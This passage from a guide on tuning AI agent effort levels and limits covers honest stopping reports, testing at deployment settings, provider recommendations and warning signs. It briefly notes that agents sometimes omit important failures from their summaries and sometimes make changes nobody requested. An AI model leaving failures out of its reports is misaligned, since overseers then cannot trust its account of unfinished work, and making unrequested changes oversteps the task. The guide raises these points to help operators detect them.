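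Retrying also works only if the first attempt did no lasting harm. Retrying a payment, for example, may charge the customer twice.

### Stopping with an honest report

An agent that reaches its limit should usually hand over its work and say clearly what remains. For example, it might report that it changed 14 of 20 files and did not run the tests. An unfinished task that the user knows about often requires little more than another run, whereas untested work submitted as complete can cause much more damage.

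Writing the report uses tokens, so the harness has to reserve some for it. The harness should add its own record of which files changed after the last test, because agents sometimes leave important failures out of their summaries. The same kind of report is also appropriate when an agent judges a task impossible and stops early to save tokens.

If the developer's program ignores the code that the software returns when a run reaches a limit, the user may mistake the interrupted run for a finished one.

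### Testing the agent as it will run

An agent's failure rate at high effort is a poor guide to its failure rate at low effort, because the setting can change its actions as well as its thinking. Tests should use the same effort setting, harness, prompt, tools and limits as the agent in use. For instance, LangChain's agent scored lower at xhigh effort because of timeouts, which would not have occurred in a test without time limits.

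Upgrading from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying an effort level lowers the effort, because Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium.

Internal tests can miss problems even when run at the right setting. After reversing its lower default in Claude Code, Anthropic promised broader tests and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. It also said more of its staff would use the public version.

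An average score can also hide serious losses on a small group of tasks. In this invented example, an agent does 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are long.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 950 short tasks | 98% | 98% |
| Success on 50 long tasks | 80% | 40% |
| Average success | 97.1% | 95.1% |

Low effort reduces the average success rate by only two points, but it triples failures on long tasks from 10 to 30. If each failure costs $500, the 20 extra failures add $10,000 in losses, or $10 per task across the whole set. Reporting results separately by task length and cost of failure would reveal the problem.

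A model can also fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort, even when it solves more tasks overall. When Sun and colleagues raised the effort of Inkling, an open model, from low to medium on GPQA Diamond, it gained 21 questions and lost five, a net gain of 16. It had solved each of those five at least once in four attempts at low effort but failed them every time at medium. Some of those losses may be chance, so an operator who finds such a task should run it several more times before deciding that higher effort causes the failure.

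Testing is much less useful for very rare errors. If an agent completes n test runs without a harmful error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs on realistic tasks. For an action that could cause a very large loss, requiring approval may be more practical than testing that thoroughly.

### What the providers recommend

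The three largest providers all recommend less thinking for simple tasks, but differ on where to start with agents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High on most models, medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Medium on GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Simple tasks | Low | None or low, where supported | Minimal or low |
| Coding and multi-step work | High on Fable 5.2; on Sonnet 5.5, medium for well-specified tasks and high for harder ones | Medium or high, with tests of both for complex work | The highest level for advanced coding and planning |
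| Output cap | Large at high effort and above on Fable 5.2 | At least 25,000 tokens at first | Lower the thinking level instead of setting a small cap |

Google's guide does not list Gemini 4, so its advice may not apply to the newest models. Google Cloud also recommends the high setting for generating verified code and for advanced tool use.

Anthropic and OpenAI advise using xhigh only where the developer's own tests show a benefit. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends max only for measuring the most the model can do and for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter. It advises developers to start at xhigh when using Opus 4.8 for coding, but at high when using Fable 5.2.

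Anthropic warns that low effort makes Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in agents with long prompts. This supports the view that limits make agents hasty, at least for this small model, but Anthropic gives no figures.

A separate guide from Anthropic recommends lowering the effort on a leading model before switching to an older or smaller one, because the leading model may need fewer corrections. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the more expensive model and the guide includes no measurements. Developers can test the claim by comparing the full cost of each correct result, including the cost of the time people spend on corrections.

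### Signs that a limit is wrong

The most useful signal is how often runs end at each limit. If many runs hit the step limit while still making progress, the limit is probably too low. If they hit it while repeating the same failed command, raising it may only make the failures more expensive.

Runs that end well below every limit need attention too. If an agent edits code and finishes without running the tests, its effort setting may be too low, or it may lack an instruction to test. Anthropic's guide lists missed instructions and long tasks that end early as signs of too little effort. In *GPT-5 Reasoning Effort Impact on Agent Performance*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described an agent that made a single round of searches at low effort and answered from partial information. At medium effort, it usually made a second round to resolve what was unclear.

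Signs of too much effort include longer answers that are no better, changes that nobody requested, and correct answers that the agent reaches and then abandons. Operators can track how often people correct the agent's work, and compare token and tool call counts before and after each model update. If the agent suddenly reads fewer files or does fewer tests, that is a good reason to inspect some runs by hand, even if the average score has not changed.
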